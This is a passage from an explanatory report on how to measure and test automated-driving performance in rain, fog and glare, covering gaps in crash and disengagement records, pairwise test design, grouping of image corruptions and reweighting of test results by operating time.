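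Other companies' records are even less useful. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The IIHS researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and exclude other cases, such as those where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. Together, these steps removed about a quarter of the reported crashes. Human crash data instead undercounts crashes, because about half go unreported.

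Reporting rules change as well. Until an amendment in 2025, scraping a car's underside on a car park ramp counted as a crash. NHTSA (2026) has since asked to extend the reporting scheme with streamlined requirements. A drop in reported crashes after such a change could reflect safer driving or just narrower reporting rules.

Investigations show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility from causes such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Those reports are a good reason to include glare and dust in a benchmark, but they can't be used to decide how much weight each should get without data on the miles driven in those conditions.

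| Record | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weather-station data | How often rain or fog occurs in an area | Whether vehicles were driving in it |
| Crash reports | Which kinds of crash occur | Mileage in each condition |
| Disengagement reports | When a test driver or the software ended automated driving | Whether a crash would have followed |
| Recalls and investigations | A specific defect or suspected defect | How often it occurs across the fleet |
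| Service suspensions | Conditions the operator chose to avoid | How the vehicles would have performed |

Service suspensions affect all the other records. Leggett (2026), in *Robotaxis must improve sensor infrastructure to weather climate risk*, calls extreme weather a material risk for robotaxi providers. An operator that stops its cars before a storm is probably acting sensibly, but its crash rate covers only the weather in which it kept driving. If a competitor drove through the storm and had one crash, its record would look worse even if its perception were better. Disengagement counts have a similar bias because a cautious test driver takes over early and therefore more often.

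Better logging could fill part of the gap. The EU rule requires vehicles to record events such as system failures, detected collisions and emergency stops, with the date, time and position. It does not require them to record the weather, but an analyst could look that up from the time and position. Vehicles would still need to log their ordinary driving hours in the same way, because an analyst cannot calculate a rate from events alone.

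Even perfect records would accumulate slowly. It takes about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If fog makes up 1% of operating time, showing this for fog alone takes about 3 billion hours of normal service.

### Sampling from too many combinations

Tests therefore have to supply much of the evidence on rare conditions, but these conditions combine in too many ways to test them all. For example, four factors with three settings each give 81 combinations. Pairwise testing, a common shortcut, uses a small set of tests in which every pair of settings from different factors occurs at least once. Nine tests are enough in this example.

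| Test | Rain, mm/h | Visibility | Light | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Clear | Day | Normal |
| 2 | 0 | 300 m | Low sun | Drops on lens |
| 3 | 0 | 150 m | Night | Lidar turned 0.5° |
| 4 | 2 | Clear | Low sun | Lidar turned 0.5° |
| 5 | 2 | 300 m | Night | Normal |
| 6 | 2 | 150 m | Day | Drops on lens |
| 7 | 10 | Clear | Night | Drops on lens |
| 8 | 10 | 300 m | Day | Lidar turned 0.5° |
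| 9 | 10 | 150 m | Low sun | Normal |

Any two settings from different columns appear together in exactly one row. The method suits fusion models, in which one sensor can hide a weakness in another until both are degraded. The nine tests include only a third of the possible triples, so they would miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once unless those settings shared a row. Some rows may also be unrealistic. Low sun rarely shines through fog and heavy rain, so a tester might replace test 9 with more plausible conditions that cover the same pairs.

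Another approach is to test only one of several corruptions that have similar effects. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach* (2023) started with nine corruptions of simulated camera images. Applying them across their severity ranges and adding a clean version produced 28 datasets of 5,400 images for city roads and another 28 for highways. Using one image detector, the study grouped corruptions whose effects overlapped and kept one from each group. For example, fog also represented rain. At the stricter similarity setting, four of the nine types remained, which cuts the 28 datasets to 14 based on the study's severity ranges.

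Grouping conditions saves effort, but the groups may not apply to another sensor. On nuScenes-C, fog reduces the lidar-only CenterPoint's mAP by 26% and rain by only 5%, so its performance in fog is a poor guide to its performance in rain. The effect of fog also depends on the type of road. As visibility fell from 200 to 20 metres, the image detector's AP dropped by 69% in the city and 49% on the highway, so a team that tested fog only on highways would underestimate the loss in town.

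Neither method determines how much to test each condition. ISO 34505 covers ways to evaluate test cases by frequency, criticality and complexity, as well as coverage, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. de Gelder (2025) describes similar measures in a European safety assurance framework. A rare but dangerous condition would get less testing if weighted by frequency than by criticality, but a tester can sample by one measure and then correct for the other.

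Suppose dense fog makes up 1% of operating time and a team can run 1,000 independent tests. If it samples in proportion to time, only 10 tests are in fog. Suppose it instead runs 500 tests in fog and 500 in clear air, and sees 50 failures in fog and one in clear air. The failure rates are then 10% and 0.2%, and weighting them by operating time gives an overall rate for normal service of 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.3%. The fog estimate has a margin of about 2.6 percentage points, which is much more precise than 10 tests would give. The overall rate depends on the 1% figure being right, so the team should also publish the separate rates so that an operator in a foggier city can reweight them.
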